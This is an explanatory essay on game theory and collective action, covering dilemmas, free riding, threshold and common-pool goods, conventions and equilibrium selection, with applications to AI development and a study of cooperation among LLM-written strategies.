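# Game theory and the steering of groups toward shared ethical principles

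## Games, equilibria and what it means to steer a group

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) traces its foundations to a 1944 treatise by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. John Nash and others extended the theory in the 1950s, and it then spread through the social sciences. It matters to ethics partly because it explains a common way groups go wrong. Every member may want everyone to follow a rule, such as "take no more than your share" or "test before release", yet the group may still not follow it. For example, fishing crews can empty a lake that each of them would rather keep stocked. The members of a group may be people, firms, states or AI agents, as long as they have aims and options. To *steer* such a group is to deliberately change its incentives,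 information, rules or motives so that it starts following a chosen principle and continues to do so.

A game consists of players, strategies and payoffs. The *players* are the parties who choose. A *strategy* is a player's complete plan for what to do in every situation that could arise. In a game with a single move, it is just that move. A *payoff* is a number that represents how much a player likes an outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the player likes more. Payoffs need not represent money or self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that members of a group who rationally pursue goals of any kind may all achieve less than if they had not done so. For example, two well-intentioned relief agencies, each devoted to its own refugees, can bid against each other for the same trucks until both deliver less aid.

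The scope for steering a group depends on how far the players' payoffs agree. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a Cooperative AI Foundation course unit on cooperation among AI systems, sorts games by this agreement. In a fully cooperative game, whatever is good for one player is equally good for the rest, and in a fully competitive game it is bad for the rest. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. The Foundation thinks that most real interactions are mixed. It considers the objection that designers could simply build friendly, altruistic AI agents, and answers that developers also have financial reasons to build agents that are strategic and hard to exploit.

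### Two small tables

The best-known mixed-motive game goes back to early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker supplied the story that goes with it. A prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can only get them token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent *complies* with the principle "do not inform on your partner", and confessing *defects* from it. With 3 for the best result and 0 for the worst, the *prisoner's dilemma* looks like this, Row's payoff coming first in each cell:

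| | Column complies | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column complies, Row gets 2 by complying and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by complying and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by one unit in either case, so it is a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. The same holds for Column, so both defect and each gets 1, when each could have had 2 if both had complied. Row needs to know only its own payoffs to reason this way. Reassurance is therefore useless, because Row would defect even if it were certain that Column would comply.

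A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Checking the four cells of the table shows that the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. Nash proved that every game with finitely many strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random between their options. So a group will always have some equilibrium, but it may be a bad one.

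Economists judge whether an outcome is "bad" in this sense by whether it allows a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from both defecting to both complying is such a change, but neither player can make it alone. The AI Safety Book's chapter *Game Theory* gives this as a reason why a race to build AI might continue even if all the racers agreed that it risked catastrophe. Another chapter, *Collective Action Problems*, adds that making each AI system reliable would not remove the danger, since the harm can come from how parties interact.

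The Pareto test is weak, though, because an outcome can pass it even when one player exploits the other. When Row complies and Column defects, Column gets 3. Every other cell gives Column less, so no move away from this one is a Pareto improvement.

Flood and Dresher doubted that equilibria were the natural solutions of games, and their two colleagues did not settle into constant defection over a hundred rounds. In written comments to Flood and Dresher, Nash pointed out that this does not show that defecting would be irrational in a single round. The tables describe one round, so long dealings between the same parties need a separate analysis.

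A small change in the payoffs gives a very different game. Two hunters can catch a stag if both go after it, an image that goes back to a passage in Rousseau, and either can catch a hare alone. An earlier edition of the prisoner's dilemma entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gives typical payoffs for this *stag hunt*:

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
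| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither choice is dominant now, because each hunter does best by matching the other. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Both hunters prefer the first, but they may not reach it. If Row thinks that Column will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p on average and hunting hare is worth 3 for certain, so Row should hunt stag only if p is above three quarters. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and hunts hare. Equilibrium selection, the problem of which equilibrium a group ends up in, is a large subject.

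The games differ in two quantities, which the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* calls greed and fear. Greed is what a player gains by defecting on a partner who complies. Fear is what a player gains by defecting when the partner defects too. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both are 1. In the stag hunt, greed is minus 1, because leaving the hunt loses a unit, and fear is 3. The agenda counts both games as social dilemmas. A narrower definition, also common, excludes the stag hunt by limiting *social dilemma* to situations in which each party gains by defecting although all would be better off if all complied.

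The difference matters for steering because an open first move can overcome the fear that others won't cooperate, but not the temptation to take advantage of them. If the first hunter sets off after the stag in plain view, the second has every reason to follow, and the first, knowing this, sets off. David Hume described the other case in the eighteenth century. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart. Both would gain by helping each other, but the one whose corn is harvested on the first day has no reason to return the favour on the second. His neighbour foresees this and does not help him, and both lose their harvests. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the subject, similarly distinguishes situations in which individual and collective interests diverge from those in which they converge, and finds that collective action is generally easier when they converge.

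Some theorists, including Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, conclude that the problem of getting rational players to comply in a true prisoner's dilemma has no solution, because mutual compliance is not an equilibrium of that game. That seems right, so someone trying to steer a group should examine whether the situation really is a prisoner's dilemma and what would turn it into a different game.

### Ten parties

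Most groups have more than two members, and an example with ten brings out what changes. Each of ten parties decides whether to comply with some principle. Complying costs a party 4.5 and gives 1 to each of the ten, itself included. If k parties comply, everyone receives k and the compliers pay 4.5 out of it, so a complier ends with k − 4.5 and a defector with k. One party's choice then looks like this:

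| Others who comply | Its payoff if it complies | Its payoff if it defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 |

In every row, defecting yields 3.5 more than complying, because a complier spends 4.5 and gets 1 of it back. Defecting is therefore the dominant strategy. If everyone reasons this way, nobody complies and each party gets 0 instead of the 5.5 each would get if all complied. Full compliance does not last, because a party that defected alone among nine compliers would get 9.

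The group as a whole, however, gains from compliance. Each complier gives up 4.5 and produces 10, a net gain of 5.5, so the total payoff is 5.5 times the number of compliers and is highest when all ten comply. Going from no compliers to ten is a Pareto improvement, but going from nine to ten is not, because the last defector's payoff drops from 9 to 5.5. That party may well resist full compliance, even though everyone would have welcomed it when no one was complying.

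The benefit in this example is a *public good*, meaning it reaches everyone, including those who did not help produce it. Experimenters often use a game of the same form, in which each of n players may put an amount c into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot by m and divides it equally among all players. Each contribution gives every player mc/n, so contributing leaves the contributor worse off if m is less than n, and benefits the group as a whole if m is more than 1. There is a dilemma whenever m is between 1 and n. The ten-party example has c = 4.5 and m of about 2.2, which is well within that range.

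The previous result depends on the benefit growing evenly with each complier. Suppose instead that every party gets 10 if all ten comply and nothing otherwise, as when a single polluter would spoil a lake. Full compliance still gives each party 5.5, but a party that defects from it gets 0, so full compliance is now an equilibrium, as universal defection still is. The game has become a stag hunt with ten players. Complying is worthwhile only if the chance that all nine others comply is above 45 percent. If they decide independently, each of them has to be about 92 percent likely to comply. The cost of complying and the greatest possible benefit are unchanged, but the obstacle is now fear that someone else will defect, rather than greed.

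### Stable principles and good ones

In these terms, a *shared principle* is a rule that assigns each player a strategy. It is stable if those strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by departing from the principle while the others follow it. Stability does not depend on whether the principle is good, so a bad principle can be stable and a good one unstable.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described a duty that is not an equilibrium. Two soldiers with mortars guard a mountain pass. If both stay at their posts, they will stop the enemy but almost certainly be injured. If both flee, the enemy takes the pass and captures them. If one stays, he dies holding off the attack, and the other has just enough time to escape. The payoffs have the pattern of the first table above. Duty requires staying, and both soldiers are better off if both stay than if both flee, yet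 each does better to run whatever the other does. A promise to stay would not help much, since each would have the same reason to break it. Ullmann-Margalit thought that the soldiers needed something to chain them to their mortars, and that moral norms do this through people's commitment to keep promises and to sanction those who break them.

Footbinding is an example of a cruel equilibrium. Groups may keep up such a practice although each would rather stop, because each wrongly believes that the others are committed to it. Each is still right that the others follow the practice, and given that, no group wants to stop alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ethics describes work by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showing that almost any norm can become stable if enough people are willing to punish those who break it. The fact that a principle has lasted is therefore poor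 evidence that it is a good one.

It also matters who counts as the group. A reliable rule of silence would benefit both robbers but not the people they rob next. A payoff table shows only the players' payoffs, so an arrangement can be a Pareto improvement for them while seriously harming people outside the game. Game theory offers little help with this problem. The same entry observes that research on bad norms has focused far more on why they arise and how they change than on what makes them bad. Moral argument has to establish that a principle is worth following, and game theory can then help work out what it would take for a group to follow it.

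### Four questions about any principle

Someone who wants to steer a group toward a principle first has to ask whether following it is stable. It is unstable in the ten-party example but stable in the version where the benefit requires all ten parties to follow the principle.

A group may be unable to move from its current equilibrium to one that follows a shared principle. In the stag hunt, when all the hunters chase hares, none gains by being the first to switch to stag, even though they all know that hunting stag together is a better equilibrium.

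The ten parties have only one principle to consider, so they don't have to agree on which to adopt. Real groups often have several, each better for everyone than none, and their members rank them differently. Stastny (2021) notes that scholars of international relations, law and evolutionary game theory have all found the prisoner's dilemma inadequate for this reason.

If the answer to any of these questions is no, can anyone change the game? Sometimes it needs less changing than it seems to. The forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* argues that many apparent prisoner's dilemmas are really stag hunts, because the players will meet again, have reputations to lose, can sign enforceable contracts or know a good deal about how the others think. The "most" in the title is a strong claim, but any of these features can turn a prisoner's dilemma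 into a stag hunt, and it may be possible to add them where they are missing.

A group can be steered by changing its members' payoffs, information, rules or motives. In the ten-party example, a fine of 4 on each defector would make complying dominant, because defecting gains only 3.5. Letting the parties watch one another choose can reassure a nervous stag hunter, but by itself new information won't make parties comply if they do better to defect whatever they see. New rules change which moves are open. For example, the ten could be allowed to sign a binding pledge that takes effect only once all have signed. If everyone would otherwise defect, signing could never leave a party worse off and might gain it 5.5. A party would also comply if its motives changed so that it valued each unit of the others' gain at 0.4 of a unit of its own, because the 9 units its act gives them would be worth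 3.6 to it, more than the 3.5 it loses.

Not all of this is cooperation in the sense used in Barfuss's *Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, which is a group's ability to act together voluntarily toward a common interest. A fine, for example, steers people who would rather not go along. Somebody also has to catch the defectors and collect the money. That work takes effort and benefits everyone, including those who leave it to others, so a group that cannot get its members to comply with a rule may have the same difficulty getting them to enforce it.

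## Free riding on principles that are costly to follow

A party *free rides* on a principle when it benefits from others' compliance without taking on its share of the burden. All ten parties in the example above have reason to free ride. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two results. Sometimes so many parties hold back that nobody produces the benefit. At other times some comply, but the group gets less than it would like because the rest leave the work to them.

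Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that rational, self-interested people will not act for their common interest unless their group is quite small or somebody coerces or separately rewards them. Many social scientists had taken for granted that a group with a common interest would act on it, much as a single person does. Olson thought his claim was true even when the members agreed unanimously on the goal and on how to reach it. If he is right, persuading everyone to endorse a principle may not change how many follow it.

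He supposes that an act costs C and is worth V to the whole group, and that the party that acts receives a fraction F of that value. The party gains by acting alone only if F × V is more than C. In the ten-party example, V is 10 and F is one tenth, so F × V is 1, well below the cost of 4.5.

Olson called a group *privileged* if at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone. In a large, or *latent*, group, no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone else, so nobody reacts when a member stops contributing, and nobody has a reason to start. In an *intermediate* group, no member would provide the good alone, but the others would notice if one stopped contributing. Olson thought that theory could not predict what intermediate groups would do, since the fear that others would stop too might or might not keep a member contributing.

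### When size matters

Olson gave three reasons why larger groups do worse. Each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, a few members are less likely to gain enough together to cover the cost, and organising the group costs more. The first reason depends on whether newcomers reduce each member's benefit. Each member may get 1 from an act of compliance that keeps the air clean, however many others breathe it. But if the members of a partnership divide fixed earnings of, say, 10, each newcomer leaves less for the rest. The table gives the net gain from one act of compliance that costs 4.5.

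| Members | Complier's gain if each member gets 1 | Group's gain | Complier's gain if members divide 10 | Group's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | −3.5 | 5.5 | −3.5 | 5.5 |
| 100 | −3.5 | 95.5 | −4.4 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | −3.5 | 995.5 | −4.49 | 5.5 |

With clean air, group size has no effect on the temptation to defect. A member loses 3.5 by complying whether the group has ten members or a thousand, although the larger group loses far more when cooperation fails. In the partnership, Olson's claim that larger groups are more prone to free riding holds. Two partners both comply, because each gets back 5 for the 4.5 it contributes, but with three partners each does better by defecting. Each further partner increases the temptation by less, since a complier can never lose more than the 4.5 it contributes.

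A larger group can even help when one act serves everyone at a fixed cost, because the group is more likely to contain somebody who values the good enough to provide it alone. Olson conceded such a case in a footnote, but called it empirically trivial and noted that the group would still get only a tiny fraction of what it would want.

His evidence on size is suggestive at best. He cites John James, who found that in a large bank, subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. But a bank might keep its working committees small just to shorten the discussions, which would produce the same numbers without any free riding.

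### Unequal members and separate rewards

Members with more at stake may comply when others don't. If half of the 10 units from each act go to one large party and the other nine parties split the rest, the large party gives up 4.5 units by complying and gets 5 back. It complies and ends up 0.5 ahead, while each of the nine gets about 0.56 for doing nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it could help to explain why large countries seem to carry disproportionate shares of the burden of NATO and the United Nations. Someone steering a group can therefore often start with the party that has the most to gain, but the group may get no further, as in this example, where only one of the ten parties complies.

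An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that several members may also gain by acting together without the rest. In the original ten-party example, five compliers each receive 5 and give up 4.5, for a net gain of 0.5, while the five outsiders each receive 5 and give up nothing. The compliers cannot punish the outsiders by stopping, because they would hurt themselves. They also have to keep one another from defecting, since each would still gain 3.5 by doing so.

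Olson argued that latent groups need *selective incentives*, which are rewards or penalties that members receive individually according to whether they contributed. A trade union, for example, can offer its members discounted insurance. Olson said such an incentive must be worth more than the member's share of the cost. In the table above, a reward slightly above 4.5 would therefore work in a group of any size, although somebody would have to pay for it.

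Olson also saw a problem with the kind of pledge described earlier, which binds nobody until everyone has signed. If the pledge can take effect with one signature missing, each party would rather be the one that doesn't sign. If it needs every signature, each party can refuse to sign until the others pay it. In the ten-party example, the other nine stand to gain 49.5 between them, so the last to sign could ask for a large payment. All ten might hold out to be last, and the pledge would fail.

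### Three kinds of benefit

How a steerer should proceed depends on how the benefit changes with the number of parties that comply. In the formulas below, n is the total number of parties and x is the number that comply, including the party itself if it complies.

| Structure | Payoff if the party complies | Payoff if it defects |
|---|---|---|
| Linear public good | bx − c | bx |
| Threshold good | B − c if x ≥ m, otherwise −c | B if x ≥ m, otherwise 0 |
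| Common-pool resource (one round) | S/2n | S/n |

In a *linear public good*, each act of compliance costs the complier c and gives b to every party. The ten-party example has b = 1 and c = 4.5. Each additional complier adds the same benefit to the group, so a steerer can win parties over one at a time and see results from the first. But each party needs its own reason to comply, because compliance by others does not make complying worthwhile.

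A *threshold good* benefits every party, but only if enough of them comply. Suppose that each of ten parties gains 10 if at least six comply, and that each party that complies gives up 4.5. A party's choice then matters only if exactly five others comply, so complying is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above 45 percent. If the nine others decide independently and are all equally likely to comply, that chance is never more than 26 percent, however likely each one is to comply. A party that expects the others to behave this way will not comply, even though the group would gain 73 in total if six did.

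Naming the six in advance changes this, because each of them then knows that the benefit fails without its compliance. If it trusts the other five to comply, it can expect to gain 5.5 by complying too. So a steerer facing a threshold should assign the work instead of asking everyone to do as much as possible. A seventh complier would lose 4.5 and add nothing to the benefit. But the four parties left off the list do better than the six on it, so the parties may well fight over who has to be on it.

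A *common-pool resource* is a stock, such as fish in a lake, that anyone can use and that shrinks with use. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, use a version simple enough to work out by hand. A party that defects takes twice as much as one that holds back. If x of the n parties hold back, the harvest reduces the present stock S to S′ = Sx/2n. The stock then grows to S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/K), but never above K, the most that the lake can hold.

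Ten crews fish a lake that holds 40 units of fish. If all hold back, each takes 2 units, and the remaining 20 grow back to 40. If one crew takes 4 while the others hold back, the stock recovers only to 37.8. That crew gains 2 units, and if everyone holds back from then on, the lower stock reduces its later catches by only about 0.23 units in total. But if all ten crews take 4, they catch every fish and the stock never recovers.

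Partial compliance can still leave the lake with no fish. If nine of the ten crews hold back in every round, the stock settles at about 86 percent of what the lake can hold. With seven it settles at about 20 percent, and with six it falls to zero. In this model the fish survive only if more than two thirds of the crews hold back, so a campaign that raised compliance from two crews to six would only delay the collapse. A steerer therefore needs to know the state of the stock as well as the number of compliers. A depleted stock can still recover if enough crews hold back before the fish are gone.

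### Where problems in AI fall

*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* classifies problems by whether interests diverge, what kind of good is involved, and whether the outcome depends on one actor or several. A good is *excludable* if its provider can keep others from using it, and *rivalrous* if one party's use leaves less for the rest. Interests are typically easiest to align when a good is excludable and not rivalrous, because the provider can reserve it for those who have contributed and the supply does not run out. The public good in the ten-party example is neither excludable nor rivalrous. The fish are rivalrous but not excludable, because nobody can keep the crews off the lake.

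Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, use a single label for AI safety, but this classification splits it into several different problems. If one developer publishes a good method for testing AI systems, everyone can use it, and that developer's effort may be enough. If a single careless release could harm everyone, safety is a threshold good that needs every developer to comply. Other AI problems involve common pools. For example, Willis and colleagues mention programs gathering training data for language models, which competed so aggressively to download from small code-hosting websites that some of the sites went down.

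The review finds three main types of remedy in the literature: government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community concerned. It recommends a mix, since no single type is likely to solve all the problems. The structures above are one reason for this, because a fixed fine could be enough to protect a linear public good but would not determine which parties to a threshold good should comply.

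### What people do in the laboratory

People free ride less than these payoffs suggest, at least at first. In the usual experiment, a few people play the common-pot game described earlier for several rounds with real money. Contributions typically start at around half of what the players could give and then fall over the rounds. Not everyone, then, is playing the dominant strategy, which is to give nothing from the start, but generosity alone would not explain the decline.

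The usual explanation is *conditional cooperation*. Many people will give if others do, but they don't want to give much more than the others. A single free rider can then cause contributions to fall. Suppose that three of four players give 60 out of 100 in the first round and the fourth never gives anything. The average is 45. If the three then match the previous round's average each time, they give 45, then about 34, and less than 5 by the tenth round, although none of them meant to exploit anyone. Contributions would fall in a similar way if players gradually learned that keeping their money pays, so the decline alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

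The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related motive, the wish not to be a "sucker" on whose contributions others free ride. This can keep people from contributing even when contributing would benefit them. The wish to earn other people's good opinion encourages them to contribute, but the entry reports experiments confirming that this motive weakens as groups grow. Any test of this effect has to keep the benefit to each member constant as the group grows. Otherwise it may measure only the effect of the shrinking share in Olson's argument.

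Conditional cooperators, who would rather match others than exploit them, are easier to steer than the money payoffs alone would imply. They are playing a game closer to a stag hunt, so credible news that others are complying can raise compliance. The news has to be true, and one visible free rider can undo its effect. Punishing free riders is another remedy, and psychologists have also reduced slacking in groups by setting group goals and by letting members see how much each of them does.

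### What language models write

Willis and colleagues tested all three structures on strategies written by large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, which are smaller and cheaper than their developers' leading models. Each model described a strategy in words, then turned it into a program. The researchers asked for either a "Collective" attitude, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", or a "Selfish" one, using words such as "opportunistic". They generated 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, for a total of 9,216.

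The programs played three kinds of game, each lasting 20 rounds. After each round, they received the number of others that had complied, but not which ones. The public goods game is the earlier common-pot game, with a stake of 1 and a pot that doubles. In the threshold game, everyone gets 2 if at least half comply, and defectors keep an extra 1. The third is the lake game.

To compare the strategies, the researchers ran each one against all 5,461 possible histories of opponents' play in a four-player game of seven rounds. In the public goods game, Claude's Collective strategies complied 68 percent of the time and its Selfish ones 8 percent. GPT's figures were almost the same, at 67 and 9, but Gemini's were closer together, at 39 and 14. Many Collective strategies were conditional cooperators. A typical one from Claude complied in the first round, and then whenever at least half of the other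 players had complied in the previous round. Below half, it became less likely to comply as the number of compliant players fell. In the lake game, all three models wrote strategies for the word "collective" that were closer to the Selfish strategies than to those they wrote for its three synonyms.

The researchers then mixed each model's Collective and Selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 and measured total welfare on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. The models ranked differently in each game:

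- In the public goods game, Gemini did well even in groups made up entirely of Selfish strategies, largely because these often complied in the first round. Welfare among Claude's and GPT's strategies collapsed once the Collective share fell to around 40 percent, and groups with a Selfish majority from GPT came close to the worst possible result.
- In the threshold game, Claude needed about 40 percent Collective strategies for high welfare, GPT about 45 and Gemini about 50. Above that, the groups complied more than they needed to and wasted the effort. Groups with a Selfish majority got worse faster as they grew.
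- In the lake game, Gemini did well with any mixture in groups of four, but in groups of 64 even its all-Collective groups reached only 50 percent. All-Collective groups from Claude and GPT did well at every size, while their groups with a Selfish majority did worse the larger they were.

The last experiment let the mixture of models and attitudes change as users copied one another. In a simulated population of 512 users, each user had a model and an attitude and played four games per generation. Each user then compared payoffs with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other had done better. The chance of copying was 50 percent when their payoffs were equal and at most 73 percent when the other user's payoff was higher. Occasional random changes kept every option available. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations,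 across 100 runs.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Lake | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, Selfish users took over in all three games and welfare was low. Welfare in the threshold game was 23 percent, slightly below the 24 percent that a group of 64 would score if everyone always defected. Universal defection scores above the bottom of the scale, which is the case where the group misses the threshold by one complier and nearly half its members make a sacrifice that achieves nothing.

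Willis and colleagues think that small groups did better because some of them, by chance, contained only Collective users, who then earned enough for others to copy them. If half the population is Collective, this happens in about one in sixteen groups of four and in practically no groups of 64. But the public goods game also becomes harder as groups grow, because the fixed return on each contribution is split among more members. Complying lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 in a group of four and by 0.97 in a group of 64. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of group size itself from the effect of the smaller share.

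The drift depended on how strongly payoffs guided the copying, but not on how many games the users played per generation. When copying was four times as sensitive to payoffs, only 4 percent of users in the large public goods groups remained Collective, and welfare fell to 1 percent. When it was a quarter as sensitive, 23 percent remained Collective and welfare was 19 percent. A Selfish majority was not always harmful. With the more sensitive copying, 87 percent of users in the small lake groups ended up with Gemini's Selfish strategies, and welfare rose to 94 percent because those strategies manage the lake well in groups of four.

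The setting made cooperation hard. Willis and colleagues ran the models with little reasoning effort to save money and fixed each program before play began. The simulated users cared only about payoffs and could switch models without penalty. The programs could not communicate, so none could propose a rule or divide up the work in the threshold game, and because they were anonymous, none could treat a known defector differently. The researchers suggest that large deployments of AI agents will need reputations, communication or limits on what agents may do, but did not test whether any of these would stop the drift.

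## Coordination: how one convention wins and how it is replaced

The temptation to free ride disappears from the ten-party example if only compliers receive the benefit, much as members of a club might share safety reports only with one another. A party still gives up 4.5 to comply. If k parties comply, each complier still ends with k − 4.5, but a defector now gets 0.

| Others who comply | Its payoff if it complies | Its payoff if it defects |
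|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 0 |

A party gains by joining once at least four others comply. "All comply" and "none comply" are both equilibria, because a party that left when all complied would lose 5.5, and a party that complied alone would lose 3.5. No mix of compliers and outsiders is stable, since with five or more compliers the outsiders gain by joining, and with four or fewer the compliers gain by leaving. Exclusion has turned a social dilemma into a *coordination game*, a game with several equilibria in which each party wants to do what enough of the others do. Exclusion works only if the compliers can keep others from using the benefit, so it would not help with clean air or an open lake.

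A party should join if it expects more than 3.5 of the other nine to comply on average, which means each must be about 39 percent likely to comply. In the earlier version, where the benefit required all ten, the figure was 92 percent. The parties now need much less confidence in one another, but they will still fail if they all expect to fail.

If four parties commit, the fifth gains 0.5 by joining, the sixth gains 1.5, and so on up to the tenth, which gains 5.5. The first four each lose 0.5 until the fifth joins, so someone may have to pay them to start.

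Real parties differ in how many others they wait for before joining. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) illustrates Thomas Schelling's account of these thresholds with an empty dance floor. One person is willing to start, some will follow one dancer, and others will follow a few. Mark Granovetter showed that small differences in thresholds can have large effects, using an example that also works with ten parties. One party joins unprompted, another joins once one has, another once two have, and so on until all ten have joined. If the party that was waiting for one other waits for two instead, only the first joins. Average willingness has hardly changed, so a survey of average support would not show the difference.

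### Focal points and conventions

People often coordinate using details that do not appear in the payoffs. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people to name heads or tails, imagining they would win a prize for matching a partner they could not talk to. Of 42 people, 36 chose heads. He also asked where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. An option that stands out in this way is a *focal point*. Schelling's respondents came from around New Haven, whose trains arrive at Grand Central, and people from elsewhere might well have chosen another place. A public announcement can make a principle focal without any enforcement, but two rival announcements may leave the group no better off.

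In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis based his account of convention on this kind of problem. A regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it provided that they do, although another regularity could have worked instead. The members must also know all this about one another. Driving on the right is a convention in this sense. It lasts because past behaviour is the obvious guide to what other drivers will do.

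The convention that wins need not be the best one available. In his work on lock-in, which Hila describes, the economist Brian Arthur found that an inferior product can become the more useful choice once most people have adopted it. Someone who switches alone to the better product loses the advantages of using what everyone else uses.

### The better equilibrium and the safer one

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten compared equilibria in two ways in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if every player gets more in it than in any other. In a symmetric game with two players and two strategies, an equilibrium is *risk-dominant* if its strategy does better on average than the other one against a partner who is equally likely to play either.

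In the stag hunt described earlier, hunting stag is payoff-dominant, but hunting hare is risk-dominant because it has the higher expected payoff when the other hunter is equally likely to choose either. The losses from a wrong guess also favour hare. A hunter loses 1 by hunting hare when the other hunts stag, but 3 by hunting stag when the other hunts hare. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi later switched to risk dominance.

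The two criteria agree if a hare is worth only 1, because hunting stag then does better at even odds too. They also agree in the ten-party game with exclusion, where a party that gives each of the others a 50% chance of complying expects 4.5 of them to comply and gains 1 on average by joining. If the burden of complying were 6 instead of 4.5, the party would lose 0.5 on average by joining, although full compliance would still give everyone 4. Reducing the burden of following a principle can therefore help even when everyone already prefers that all follow it.

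### What occasional mistakes do

Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, showed in 1993 why risk dominance might matter over time. Suppose 100 hunters meet in random pairs. Each makes the best choice given what the others are doing now, but occasionally makes a mistake. Hunting stag is the better choice only if more than 75 percent of the others do it. Moving the group from hare to stag therefore takes about 75 mistakes at once, while moving it back takes only about 25. As mistakes become rarer, the move to stag becomes rarer relative to the move back. In the long run, the group spends nearly all its time hunting hare, wherever it started. A convention that survives rare mistakes in this way is *stochastically stable*.

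The ten parties fare better with exclusion. Four parties joining by mistake can tip the group toward compliance, but it takes six defecting by mistake to tip it back.

The long run may be too long to matter, however. If each of the 100 hunters makes a mistake 1 percent of the time, the chance of 25 mistakes in the same round is about one in a billion billion billion. Glenn Ellison found that change can come much faster when people deal only with their neighbours. Suppose the hunters stand in a circle and each meets only the two beside them. If two adjacent stag hunters switch to hare by mistake, each now has one neighbour who hunts hare, so hare is the better choice. The same is true of the stag hunters on either side of them, so two mistakes are enough to spread hare around a circle of any size.

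A group may therefore adopt a good but risky principle and later stop following it, even though no one wanted that. A steerer can guard against this by reducing what people lose by following the principle when others don't.

### One person can hold everyone back

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested whether people reach the best equilibrium. Seven groups of 14 to 16 people played a game in which, each round, everyone privately chose a whole number from 1 to 7, representing effort. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times the player's own number.

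Each player earned $1.30 if all chose 7, and 70 cents if all chose 1. Any number is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it, because going higher costs a player money without raising the minimum, and going lower reduces it. The players' interests did not conflict, since they all did best if everyone chose 7. But a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

In the first round, 31 percent of players chose 7, and no group had a minimum above 4. By the tenth round, 72 percent chose 1, and the minimum was 1 in every group. The researchers then stopped charging players for their own number, and almost everyone moved up to 7. When the charge returned, the groups fell back toward 1 despite their period of full cooperation.

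Pairs that stayed together mostly reached 7. A calculation shows why group size matters. Suppose a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is then better than choosing 1 only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above 50 percent. A single partner therefore has to be more than 50 percent likely to choose 7, while each of 14 others deciding independently has to be about 95 percent likely to do so. A member of a pair can also choose high for a few rounds and wait for the partner to follow, which one person in a group of 15 cannot usefully do.

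### Beliefs about what others do and approve

In *The Grammar of Society* (2005), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defined a *social norm* as a rule that enough members of a group know of and prefer to follow if they believe both that enough others follow it and that enough others think they should follow it too, and might punish them if they don't. A norm can therefore exist even when nobody follows it, because people don't believe these conditions are met.

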